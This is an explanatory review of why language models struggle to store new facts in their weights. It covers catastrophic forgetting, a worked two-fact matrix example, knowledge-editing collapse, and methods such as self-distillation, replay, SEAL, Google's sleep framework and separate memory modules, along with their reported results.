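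The paper's new claim about the reversal curse is less secure. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But multiple-choice questions show the possible answers. When "Love and Money" is one of the options, a model with only a one-way link can look up the band in the usual direction, find Paterson, and choose the band. Thinking might close the gap in a similar way if the model lists candidate bands and checks each one. The result is therefore compatible with the older view that next-word training stores the fact in one direction only.

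Research on hidden or latent knowledge also supports the broader claim that models contain more than they express. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) and Orgad and colleagues (2025) looked inside models and argued that they encode facts that they fail to state. Gottesman and Geva (2024) estimated how much a model knows about a subject from its internal vectors, before it had written a word. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of this knowledge may not be hidden, and that models would state it in a context closer to the original text. The two approaches have different weaknesses, since one relies on interpreting internal vectors and the other on prompts that may give clues, so their agreement adds some support to the claim.

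Recall failure is thus distinct from both the absence of a fact and its fabrication. Absence and recall failure describe the state of the weights, while fabrication describes how the model responds. A model that cannot recall Paterson's name could say so, or it could name another musician. In WikiProfile, the instructions asked only for an answer, and the models nearly always gave one, so most recall failures appeared as false statements.

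## Why writing a new fact into a finished model damages old ones

A released model stores nothing new because its weights are fixed. Developers can keep training it, and it does learn the new material, but the same training damages what the weights already held, often badly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they knew about it decades before today's chatbots existed.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, and *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their experiment. They trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the first set had dropped to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was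 zero.

People forget too, but more gradually. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They lost the first pairs little by little, while McCloskey and Cohen's network lost a similar set abruptly. McCloskey and Cohen, along with Roger Ratcliff, who reported similar results in 1990, blamed the network's use of one shared set of weights for everything it learns. Sharing weights makes neural networks useful because what they learn from one example carries over to similar ones, but it also means that adjusting the weights for a new example changes the answers to old ones. French argued that the damage depends largely on how much the network's internal patterns for old and new material overlap.

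### Two facts in one matrix

A memory that holds only two facts is enough to show the effect of overlap. The memory is a single matrix M that turns a key into a value, like the second half of the lookup table in a feed-forward step. The keys k₁ and k₂ are vectors of length one, and c is their overlap (their dot product), which is 0 for unrelated keys and 1 for identical ones. At first M holds one fact, which maps k₁ to v₁. Because k₂ partly matches k₁, it brings up a weaker copy of v₁, c·v₁.

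The standard way to write the second fact is an error-correcting update called the delta rule, which is also what ordinary training does to a single layer. It takes the difference between the right answer and the current one, v₂ − c·v₁, and adds it to the matrix under the key k₂. Now k₂ brings up exactly v₂. But k₁ overlaps with k₂, so a share c of the correction also ends up in the answer to the old question:

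answer to k₁ = v₁ + c(v₂ − c·v₁) = (1 − c²)v₁ + c·v₂

With an overlap of 0.3, the answer to the old question is 0.91v₁ + 0.3v₂. The old value is about three times as strong as the new one, so the memory would answer correctly. With an overlap of 0.9, the answer is 0.19v₁ + 0.9v₂, so the old question mostly retrieves the new fact. The new value becomes stronger than the old one above an overlap of about 0.62.

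Small overlaps add up as well. Suppose ten new facts have keys that do not overlap with each other, but each key overlaps with k₁ by 0.3. Writing each fact removes another 0.09 of v₁. After all ten writes, the answer to the old question contains 0.1 of v₁ and 0.3 of each new value, so each new value is stronger than the old one.

Training on the new fact alone damages the old one because the training run contains no information about k₁, not because the matrix lacks room for both. As long as the two keys differ at all, some matrix gives exactly the right answer to both questions. An update can reach it by adding the correction only along the part of k₂ that does not overlap with k₁, but finding that part requires k₁.

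A language model has many layers, and its keys shift as it trains, so the matrix is only an illustration. The keys of real facts probably still overlap, because sentences such as "The hometown of Anya is Princeton" and "The hometown of Boris is Leeds" share most of their words.

### A fact in only one wording

One exposure is also rarely enough to store a fact in a model's weights in a usable form, whereas a person can learn that a colleague has moved to Lyon by hearing it once. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models trained on a biography in a single wording could recite it but could not answer questions about it.

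The same holds when a finished model learns a new fact, as O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They worked with Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, mostly the 4-billion-parameter version. They used invented facts, most of which contradicted ordinary knowledge. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the model on each fact in one of two ways. Repeated-statement training repeated one sentence in two fixed formats. Varied training used 24 different examples, which reworded the fact, asked and answered a question about it, gave a consequence, or contrasted it with the usual belief.

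They then tested the model with new questions of five types. The examples here are slightly reworded.

| Type | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change phase? | It becomes liquid when colder than −10 °C. |
| Paraphrase | If Zorvathine gets colder than −10 °C, what does it do? | It turns liquid. |
| Application | How would you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C. |
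| Composition | Could a Zorvathine cup hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid? | No, the cold would melt it. |
| Counterfactual | How does cooling affect Zorvathine, unlike ordinary metals? | It melts. |

Two AI models graded the answers, once strictly and once leniently. Strict grading accepted only the conclusion the question asked for. Lenient grading also accepted answers that stated the fact without answering the question. For example, it accepted a reply to the cup question that said only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. The gap between the two scores measures how often a model could recite a fact but not use it. This gap was 26–28 percentage points after repeated-statement training on one fact and 3–4 points after varied training.

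When O'Neill and colleagues extended repeated-statement training from 24 steps to 192, the model got no better at application, composition or counterfactual questions. But when they used the 192 steps on 24 differently worded statements of the fact, with no worked consequences, the gap fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. Varied wording evidently matters more than examples of reasoning. This is a practical obstacle to learning from conversation, because a user might mention her new weight only once, and some other process would have to reword that sentence in a couple of dozen ways before training could store the fact properly.

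### Twenty facts in a row

In the main experiment, O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into the 4-billion-parameter model one after another. For each fact, they trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) and merged it into the model. After the twentieth, they tested the model on the first nineteen, with strict grading and without the counterfactual questions.

Besides ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers tried distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt. The student received the same prompt without the fact, and training moved its next-word probabilities toward the teacher's. In off-policy distillation, the student trained on answers the teacher had written in advance. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers during training, and the teacher supplied its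 probabilities for each word.

| How the model learned all twenty facts | Strict accuracy on the first nineteen |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation (two versions) | 27% and 31% |
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |

On a second set of invented facts, fine-tuning with varied examples scored 36.8%, compared with 2.9% without them. The advantage of varied examples is therefore fairly secure, but the exact scores are not. Even with the best method, the model wrongly answered more than half of the questions about facts it had recently learned.

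O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a fact survives longer if the model learned it well. They wrote one fact into the model, then ten others, and varied the training text for the first fact separately from the text for the later ones. They repeated this for 24 different first facts.

| Training for the first fact | Accuracy on it after ten repeated-statement writes | Accuracy on it after ten varied writes |
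|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the first fact was trained made no clear difference, but training the later facts on varied examples raised accuracy on the first by about 38 points. This agrees with the matrix example, where the damage to v₁ comes entirely from what later updates write under other keys. However, the researchers did not hold the size of the updates constant. Training for 24 steps on one repeated sentence changes the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, so some of the benefit may come from smaller changes rather than from variety itself.

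If overlap between updates causes the damage, reducing it should help. O'Neill and colleagues tried this with O-LoRA, a method that penalizes each new adapter for pointing in the same directions as earlier ones. The penalty cut the average overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy on application and composition questions about earlier facts was only slightly higher, at 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. This is weaker evidence against the overlap account than it looks, because the adapters hardly overlapped to begin with. The penalty also only separates the new adapter from older adapters' directions. In the matrix example, protecting old facts requires the new update to avoid the keys that old questions produce, which may lie outside those directions.

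Accuracy also fell on tasks unrelated to the invented facts. After twenty writes, even with varied examples, average accuracy on 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and following format instructions dropped from 81.0% to 62.3%. This harm was far out of proportion to the amount of information added, since twenty sentences take up a negligible part of what a model of this size can hold.

### Lost access and erasure

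A model that can no longer answer questions about a fact may still retain some of it. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the likelihood the model assigned to a standard sentence stating each fact, on a scale where 0 is the value before the model learned the fact and 1 is the value just afterward. After twenty repeated-statement writes, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases, yet a median of 69% of the gain in likelihood remained in those cases. Of the model's 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained material from a fact it had learned later. The matrix gives the same result at high overlap, where part of the old value survives but the new one outweighs it.

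O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as lost access, but acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. It depends on the likelihood of one sentence per fact. They did not recover any forgotten answers from the model or identify what blocked them, and some of the failures may reflect overall damage, since general ability also fell. Training on many short invented statements might also make all such statements more likely, in which case the 69% would partly measure familiarity with the format.

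Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, because they restored forgotten facts. They study spurious forgetting, a term Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025 for losses that brief retraining on a few old examples can undo. French's review had already described networks that seemed to have forgotten everything but relearned it very quickly, though later work found that not all forgetting was this easy to reverse.

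Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. Group A's cities, employers and other answers came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's came from the other half. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as training continued, although group A never appeared again, then declined slowly and did not recover again. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of group A declined slowly without first collapsing.

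To explain this, they built a simplified memory in which every key has a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × individual part

For two unrelated facts, α is approximately the overlap c from the matrix example. Each new fact changes the internal vectors of old facts through the shared part. When the new answers all lie in the same half, these changes point in the same direction, so the vectors of all the old facts move together toward the new answers, at a speed proportional to α. The new answers then outscore group A's answers. But the vectors barely move relative to each other, so the information that distinguishes one old fact from another survives. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared movement starts to interfere with them, because a normalization step in the network holds every vector to a fixed length. Training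 then reverses the movement, and the model can recall the old facts again. Changes specific to individual facts accumulate throughout training and cause the permanent loss.

Palit and colleagues tested this account in two models. In the small transformer, they subtracted from the model's output scores the change that group A's facts had in common, and the collapse disappeared. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on real text, they tracked real facts that the model had recalled correctly. Fine-tuning on invented people made recall of those facts collapse and then recover, while fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers made recall fall without recovering. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, but removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

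The OLMo result shows that a model can hold most of the facts it fails to state after fine-tuning. But the result comes from one fairly small model, and Palit and colleagues note that their two kinds of new facts differed in ways other than the one they wanted to test. They also trained the model on many new facts together, whereas O'Neill and colleagues wrote theirs one at a time. Removing a direction might restore O'Neill's facts too, since the intrusion of later answers looks like the same kind of movement, but that would need a separate test.

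### How far training moves the outputs

Some kinds of training do much less damage than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), where it writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, RL preserved the model's older abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did for the same improvement on the new task.

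They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. For a given question it is

KL = sum over possible answers of p × log(p ÷ q)

where p is the original model's probability for an answer and q is the fine-tuned model's. It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they diverge. In a small image-recognition network, KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34–58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

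To check that RL itself was not the reason for the reduced forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network supervised training on the correct labels that would change its outputs the least. The network forgot even less than it did with RL. RL seems to reduce forgetting because a model that learns from its own answers tends to settle on a solution close to what it already does.

The matrix example has the same property. Writing the second fact changes the answer to k₂ by v₂ − c·v₁. This damages the old fact, changing the answer to k₁ by the same amount multiplied by the overlap c. This also suggests why KL could fail as a general law, since the overlap will differ between sets of training material.

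Later results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured KL while updating models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with realistic new information. On one dataset, higher KL correlated moderately with more forgetting. On a second, biomedical dataset, higher KL often went with less forgetting, though each correlation rested on only six data points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting, and suggests this is because it leaves more of the model's internal circuits intact, which KL may not fully capture.

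The benefit of learning from one's own answers is less certain. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy distillation at equal learning rates (the learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights). In tests on a number puzzle, off-policy distillation caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison, and the learning rate mattered far more than the choice between the two. This is hard to reconcile with O'Neill and colleagues' results, where on-policy distillation kept at least twice as much. The results may differ because the puzzle trained a skill, while O'Neill and colleagues taught facts that contradicted what the model believed. But even in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, plain fine-tuning on varied examples beat every form of distillation. The safest conclusion is that smaller changes to a model's behavior usually cause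 less forgetting, and that on-policy training is one of several ways to keep the changes small. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a larger KL disrupts old knowledge and do not know whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

### Spare room and rehearsal

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting but requires proportionally more steps, and that below a certain rate the benefit stops. They had more success with replay, which mixes old material into the new training. Developers often lack the original training data, so the researchers had the model generate the old material itself. A frozen copy of the model writes random text, and during training a penalty keeps the new model's predictions on that text close to the frozen copy's. In terms of the matrix, replay supplies the information about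 old keys that training on the new fact lacks.

A model with only 2 million parameters learned four tasks in sequence, such as adding and sorting digits. Each new task made it forget the earlier ones, but replay prevented this forgetting entirely. Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, and self-generated replay almost completely prevented its scores from falling on three tests of science and general knowledge.

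Replay stops working when the weights are full. Marek and colleagues trained two 6-million-parameter models on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish alone. The first model could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could not. This may matter for commercial models, because developers train some small ones on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

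Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and only one new task. Keeping average scores up is also easier than keeping every fact. A model that writes random text will rarely mention any given obscure person, so replaying that text may protect common knowledge and general skills better than rare facts. Still, the results indicate that forgetting is avoidable in principle when the weights have spare capacity, and researchers have built several methods on the same idea.

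### Long streams of edits

Editing methods try to avoid the problem by changing as little as possible. ROME, the method Meng and colleagues used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, alters one matrix to change one fact. Keeping a model up to date would take thousands of such edits. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether editing methods could handle that many. Its benchmark, WikiBigEdit, contains 506,035 questions and answers drawn from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024.

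ROME, a revised version of it, and MEMIT, a successor designed for many facts, all collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE, which stores its edits in a separate copy of some weights, avoided collapse, but by 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen back to its level before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter did better than these specialized methods for about the first 100,000 updates, then declined to its starting level or below. It held up much longer when Thede and colleagues blended each new adapter with the previous ones instead of replacing them. A searchable store of facts outside the weights beat every method that changed the model.

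Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show how much of the collapse comes from making the edits in sequence. When they gave MEMIT 10,000 facts at once, it computed a single weight change that worked for all of them, and Llama 3 8B continued to function, but the model failed after about 2,000 when they gave MEMIT the same facts one at a time. Both runs edited the same weights, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the difference. They then derived an update that takes facts one at a time but, for a single layer, gives the same result as editing them all together, by keeping a running summary of the keys of all earlier edits.

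They also proved upper limits on the size of the edited weights after t edits. The limit grows in proportion to t if each edit ignores earlier ones, and with the logarithm of t if each edit protects the earlier keys, as the best previous methods do. With the new update, the limit stays constant. Other papers offer compatible explanations of the collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that repeated edits gradually distort the strongest directions in the weight matrices, on which general abilities depend. According to *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), recent editing methods that still work after many edits share a normalization step that limits the size of the updates and makes them increasingly independent of one another, and performance collapses immediately without it.

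Liu and colleagues' method did well on Qwen3-8B by some measures and poorly by others. These are its scores on two standard sets of edits.

| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the original prompt | 98.8% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| New answer to a reworded prompt | 54.4% | 49.0% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
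| Original answer to unrelated prompts | 11.3% | 8.8% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

The stable MMLU scores are an advance over methods that ruined the model within hundreds of edits. But on CounterFact, fewer than one in ten unrelated prompts still produced the original answer after 10,000 edits (third row), which contradicts Liu and colleagues' description of performance as high on all three editing measures. The figure was already low after 1,000 edits, so either most of the spillover happens early or the measure is very strict. The CounterFact edits also worked only about half the time when the prompt was reworded.

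## Methods that try to give models a lasting memory in their weights

Editing methods change a model one fact at a time, and after thousands of edits they also alter many answers that should stay the same. Other methods keep ordinary training but try to limit the damage it does to what the model already knows. According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, these methods usually fall into three groups: replay of old material, regularization and dynamic architectures. Regularization limits how far training can move the weights that matter most for old abilities. Dynamic architectures add capacity for new material. Many recent methods combine these approaches, and some also have the model write its own training text.

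### Training a model on its own outputs

A model with a news article in its context window can answer questions about the article without any training. Self-distillation is meant to move that ability into the weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy distillation, as O'Neill and colleagues did, with one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher's prompt contains a worked example or an article with the answer. If this works, the student learns to answer as if the article were in its own prompt.

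Shenfeld and colleagues expected this method to limit forgetting because a model with an example in its prompt still behaves much like the original model. They checked this on a task that involves choosing the right software tool for a request. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems without an example in its prompt and all of them with one. With the example, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples.

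The test of new facts used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, all of which happened after the model's training data ended. The articles contained about 200,000 tokens, and the questions and answers generated from them contained roughly five times as many. Some test questions were directly about a disaster. Others, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, didn't mention one, so the model had to use the facts without a reminder of the event.

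| Method | Direct questions, all details right | Direct questions, lenient grading | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Next-word training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The 98% is good evidence that training can store facts in a form the model can use. It is far above the 27–31% that O'Neill and colleagues got from on-policy distillation, but the two experiments measured different things. O'Neill and colleagues taught their facts one at a time and tested the earlier ones at the end. Shenfeld and colleagues taught all the articles together and tested the model before training it on anything else, so the disaster experiment shows how well a model can learn a batch of facts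 but not how long it keeps them.

Shenfeld and colleagues did test learning in sequence, but with skills, training one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. Some loss of older abilities remained even with self-distillation.

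The method depends on the model being good at learning from its prompt, so it works better in larger models. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. It also took about four times as long to train. The student sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text, because the teacher often did. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by ignoring the first few words of each answer during training, which they describe as a workaround. They leave learning from user conversations to future work.

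Replay can also use a model's own outputs, as Marek and colleagues showed with randomly generated text. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) asked whether rehearsing a few abilities also protects others that the developer did not think to rehearse. They gave a frozen copy of the model short descriptions of four tasks, including school mathematics and general knowledge. The copy generated practice questions and answers for each, and they mixed these into the training data for a new task. They then tested the model on four other, unrehearsed tasks.

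In one experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to classify the stance of Chinese texts. Its average accuracy on the four unrehearsed tasks fell by 4.3 percentage points without replay and by 4.0 points when it rehearsed a single task. When it rehearsed all four, accuracy rose by 1.1 points. The model gained nearly 28 points on the new task each time.

Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some right answers and gain others. In a separate run on medical questions, average accuracy on the unrehearsed tasks rose by 0.05 points, but 3.56% of the answers had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Cho and colleagues therefore also report

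retention = answers right both before and after training ÷ answers right before training

When all four tasks were rehearsed during training on medical questions, retention on the unrehearsed tasks was 88.7% at 0.6 billion parameters, 93.3% at 1.7 billion and 96.0% at 4 billion. Retaining 96% is high for one update, but a lasting memory needs many updates. If each one independently lost 4% of the remaining right answers, about 44% would be left after twenty. Real losses may not accumulate this way, since later training can restore an answer, but a single update is not enough to tell. A small trial with two updates gave mixed results.

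Rehearsal also takes up training time. When Cho and colleagues used 59 of a fixed total of 256 examples for replay, the worst loss on an unrehearsed task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain on medical questions also shrank, from 1.17 to 0.49. They tested abilities rather than individual facts, so it is unclear whether such rehearsal would protect what a model knows about an obscure person.

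### Models that write their own training text

A model rarely learns to use a fact from one wording, so it needs training text that puts the fact in other words. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, in which the model reads a passage and writes new training text based on it. The system then fine-tunes a copy of the model on that text and tests the copy. If the copy does better than before, a reward makes the model more likely to write similar text. Over many rounds, the model gets better at writing text that another copy can learn from.

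*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares SEAL with the paper's own method on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models had to answer without seeing the passage. The original model got 31.9% right, presumably from what it already knew or could guess. Fine-tuning without self-written text raised this to only 33.4%, while SEAL raised it to 46.7%. When the models learned 200 passages in one training run, fine-tuning without self-written text scored 32.0% and SEAL scored 43.2%. The advantage of self-written text fits the earlier findings on varied wording, but models trained with SEAL still got more than half of the questions wrong.

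SEAL takes a lot of compute because each candidate text needs its own fine-tuning run, which limits how many the model can try. Citing Zweiger and colleagues, Behrouz and colleagues also warn that repeated rounds of self-improvement can cause catastrophic forgetting.

Test-time training also changes the weights while a model is in use, but only to help with the current question. The system briefly trains the model on examples that came with the question and usually discards the changes after it answers, so nothing is kept for the next session. Behrouz and colleagues tested this on eight abstract visual puzzles with Llama 3.2 1B. Putting the examples in the prompt solved none of them, test-time training succeeded in 10% of attempts, SEAL in 72.5%, and Behrouz and colleagues' own method in 80%. With five attempts per puzzle, there were 40 attempts in all, so the last two scores differ by only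 three attempts.

### Parts that change at different speeds

Google researchers have tried to build continual learning into the model itself. Titans, which they introduced in 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights change as the model reads. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* explains that the network stores information according to how surprising it is to the model, so a passage the model could easily have predicted changes the memory little. Because the memory has a fixed size, it also needs a way to clear out old material. *Remember*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, counts learning to forget as part of the innovation.

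In November 2025 the same group presented a more general version of the idea. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, describe a model as a set of smaller learning problems, one inside another. In practice, this means that different parts of a model can update at different rates. An ordinary transformer has only the two extremes, since its attention steps work with whatever is in the context window and its feed-forward weights never change after training. Hope, the group's test model, fills the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks. One block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. While the model reads, each block collects corrections, and when its turn comes

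new weights = old weights − sum of the corrections since the last update

The fast blocks adapt quickly to new text, and the slow ones should keep only what persists across many fast updates. The Decoder reports that Hope beat Titans and ordinary transformers in tests on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, averaging about 58 across the benchmarks, compared with about 57 for Titans and about 52 for the transformer. The tests covered language, reasoning and finding details in long texts, so they do not show that Hope remembers anything from one session to the next. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results did not solve the problem of forgetting.

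Behrouz and colleagues explain why a chain of blocks is not enough. In the example above, the fast block updates ten times before the slow block updates once. Saving the fast block's contents after each update would mean writing to the slow block ten times, and each write could damage the previous ones. Their solution is the sleep framework, which Google Research announced in *The sleep framework* on October 27, 2026. The model alternates between a waking phase, when it reads new material, and a five-step sleep phase, when it takes in nothing new.

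1. The system calculates the fast block's next update, which would overwrite part of what the block has learned, but does not apply it yet.
2. It switches on a small set of unused weights in the next slower block. Each block consists of several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them to use. The new weights form another expert.
3. It trains the new expert by distillation. The teacher is the model as it was before the sleep. The student has the fast block's new weights and the new expert. Training changes only the new expert, until the student's predictions resemble the teacher's. In a second exercise, the student sees the beginning of a text by the teacher and earns a reward for continuing it with the same meaning and similar wording.
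4. It applies the fast block's update and clears any temporary experts that earlier sleeps added to that block, which frees their space.
5. The model "dreams", which means that it writes practice text about recent material, much as in SEAL. The router also picks an expert at random, so that unrelated knowledge mixes in. The system selects the most promising texts with a score based on how they would change the weights, adds a few at random, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. It rewards the model for the texts that helped.

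The third step should protect old knowledge because training does not change any existing weight in the slow block. But the new expert can still affect old answers if the router uses it for them.

On the SQuAD questions, the full method scored 48.9% after a single passage and 46.2% after 200, 2–3 points more than SEAL. Consolidation alone, without dreaming, scored 35.7% and 36.2%, about 4 points above the original model. Most of the improvement on facts therefore depended on self-written practice text, an idea the method takes from SEAL.

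The better evidence for consolidation comes from a test of learning in sequence. Models learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their training. When a standard model learned one language after the other from material in its context, its translations were much worse than when it learned only one. Hope with three consolidation stages translated both languages nearly as well as when it learned each separately, and versions with fewer stages did worse. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages. Hope's result is a success in retaining earlier learning, though the test involved only two languages.

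Behrouz and colleagues also report near-perfect answers about texts of up to 10 million tokens and better scores in competition mathematics, with Qwen3-8B improving from 73.8% to 79.2% on one set of problems. The long-text result required special training for that test, and neither result is about memory between sessions.

Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that Google's post does not mention use in any product, and that nobody outside the team has replicated the results. The new facts also came from documents rather than conversations. It is also unclear how many times a model can sleep, because it starts with a limited supply of spare experts, which are switched off until needed. A fast block can pass its contents on and reuse the space, but the slowest block has no slower block to pass its contents to.

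Another paper titled *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, uses the same metaphor for a different method. The model goes over its recent context several times and stores it in fast-changing weights before clearing the context. This is mainly a way to reduce the compute needed for long tasks, since attention takes more compute as the context grows.

### Separate modules beside a frozen model

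A more cautious approach leaves the original model unchanged and puts new knowledge in a separate network. In *MemSFT* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), that network, the memory, is a second language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first built a search system over a large set of questions and answers from one field, such as biology. For any partial answer, the system finds similar ones and checks which words came next. The researchers then trained the memory to predict the same words without searching.

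When the combined system answers a question, both models read it, and a small router decides at each word how much weight to give the memory:

final probability = (1 − λ) × main model's probability + λ × memory's probability

A value of λ near 0 leaves the main model in charge, which is what the router should choose for a general question.

Qwen3-8B scored 5.1 on a set of biology tasks involving DNA, RNA and protein sequences before any further training. Full fine-tuning raised this to 37.3 but lowered the model's average on five general tests from 80.6 to 67.0. The largest drop was in following instructions, from 84.5 to 47.3. A LoRA adapter scored lower on both, with 32.1 in biology and 63.5 on the general tests. The separate memory reached 42.8 in biology and hardly affected general performance. Wang and colleagues also attached the same memory to larger Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion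 parameters, without retraining it. Serving four models this way took 22% of the computation needed to fine-tune them.

The main drawback is that two models have to run for every answer, which adds a lot of computation when the main model is no larger than the memory. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Fusion Memory*, use a much smaller module of about 0.75 billion parameters and connect it to the inside of the main model. They divided text from Wikipedia into chunks of 32 tokens and used a search system to find the 16 most relevant passages for each chunk. The module learned to produce numerical summaries of those passages from the preceding text alone. Four of the main model's layers receive these summaries through an added attention step, so later layers can combine them with the rest of the question.

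They tested the result on six sets of factual questions, four of which require combining several facts.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.6 | 22.7 |
| Further training of the whole model | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| LoRA adapter | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| Searching for one passage | 23.4 | 20.9 |
| Deep Fusion Memory | 27.2 | 26.5 |

The gains are uneven. On one of the six sets, the module lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 41.8 to 39.5, and on another, Mistral did better with search than with the module. The text was also from December 2018, so both models had probably seen much of it in training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recall of facts already in the weights rather than from storing new ones.

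Both methods protect the main model by design, and both train a separate module once on a large body of material. Neither experiment added facts to the module later. Further training could make the module forget, as it does with other networks. The damage would stay inside the module, and a developer could remove the module to get the original model back.

Sparse memory fine-tuning is designed to prevent this damage within the memory. It uses a model with a large bank of memory slots and trains only the few slots that a new fact activates much more strongly than ordinary text does. If two facts use different slots, learning one should not damage the other. In the two-fact matrix, this corresponds to keeping the overlap between keys small.

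### User facts that fade

Keeping every fact forever would also be a mistake in a personal assistant. A user's profession may be relevant for years, but what she had for breakfast is out of date by the next day. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, built a memory that stores both kinds of fact in a small LoRA adapter on Qwen3 1.7B and lets each kind fade at its own rate.

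The adapter has 32 columns of weights, and each type of fact uses two of them, which gives 496 possible pairs. A small controller network decides whether to store a fact, how many training steps to spend on it, and how long it should last. Between events, every column shrinks according to

strength after t days = original strength × e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the lifespan setting. After 90 days, a column with τ at 25 days retains about 3% of its strength, one at 400 days about 80%, and one at 20,000 days more than 99%. Repetition strengthens a fact, and five short writes leave about as strong a trace as one write five times as long. A second adapter learns to read the columns and to answer "Unknown" when the trace is too weak.

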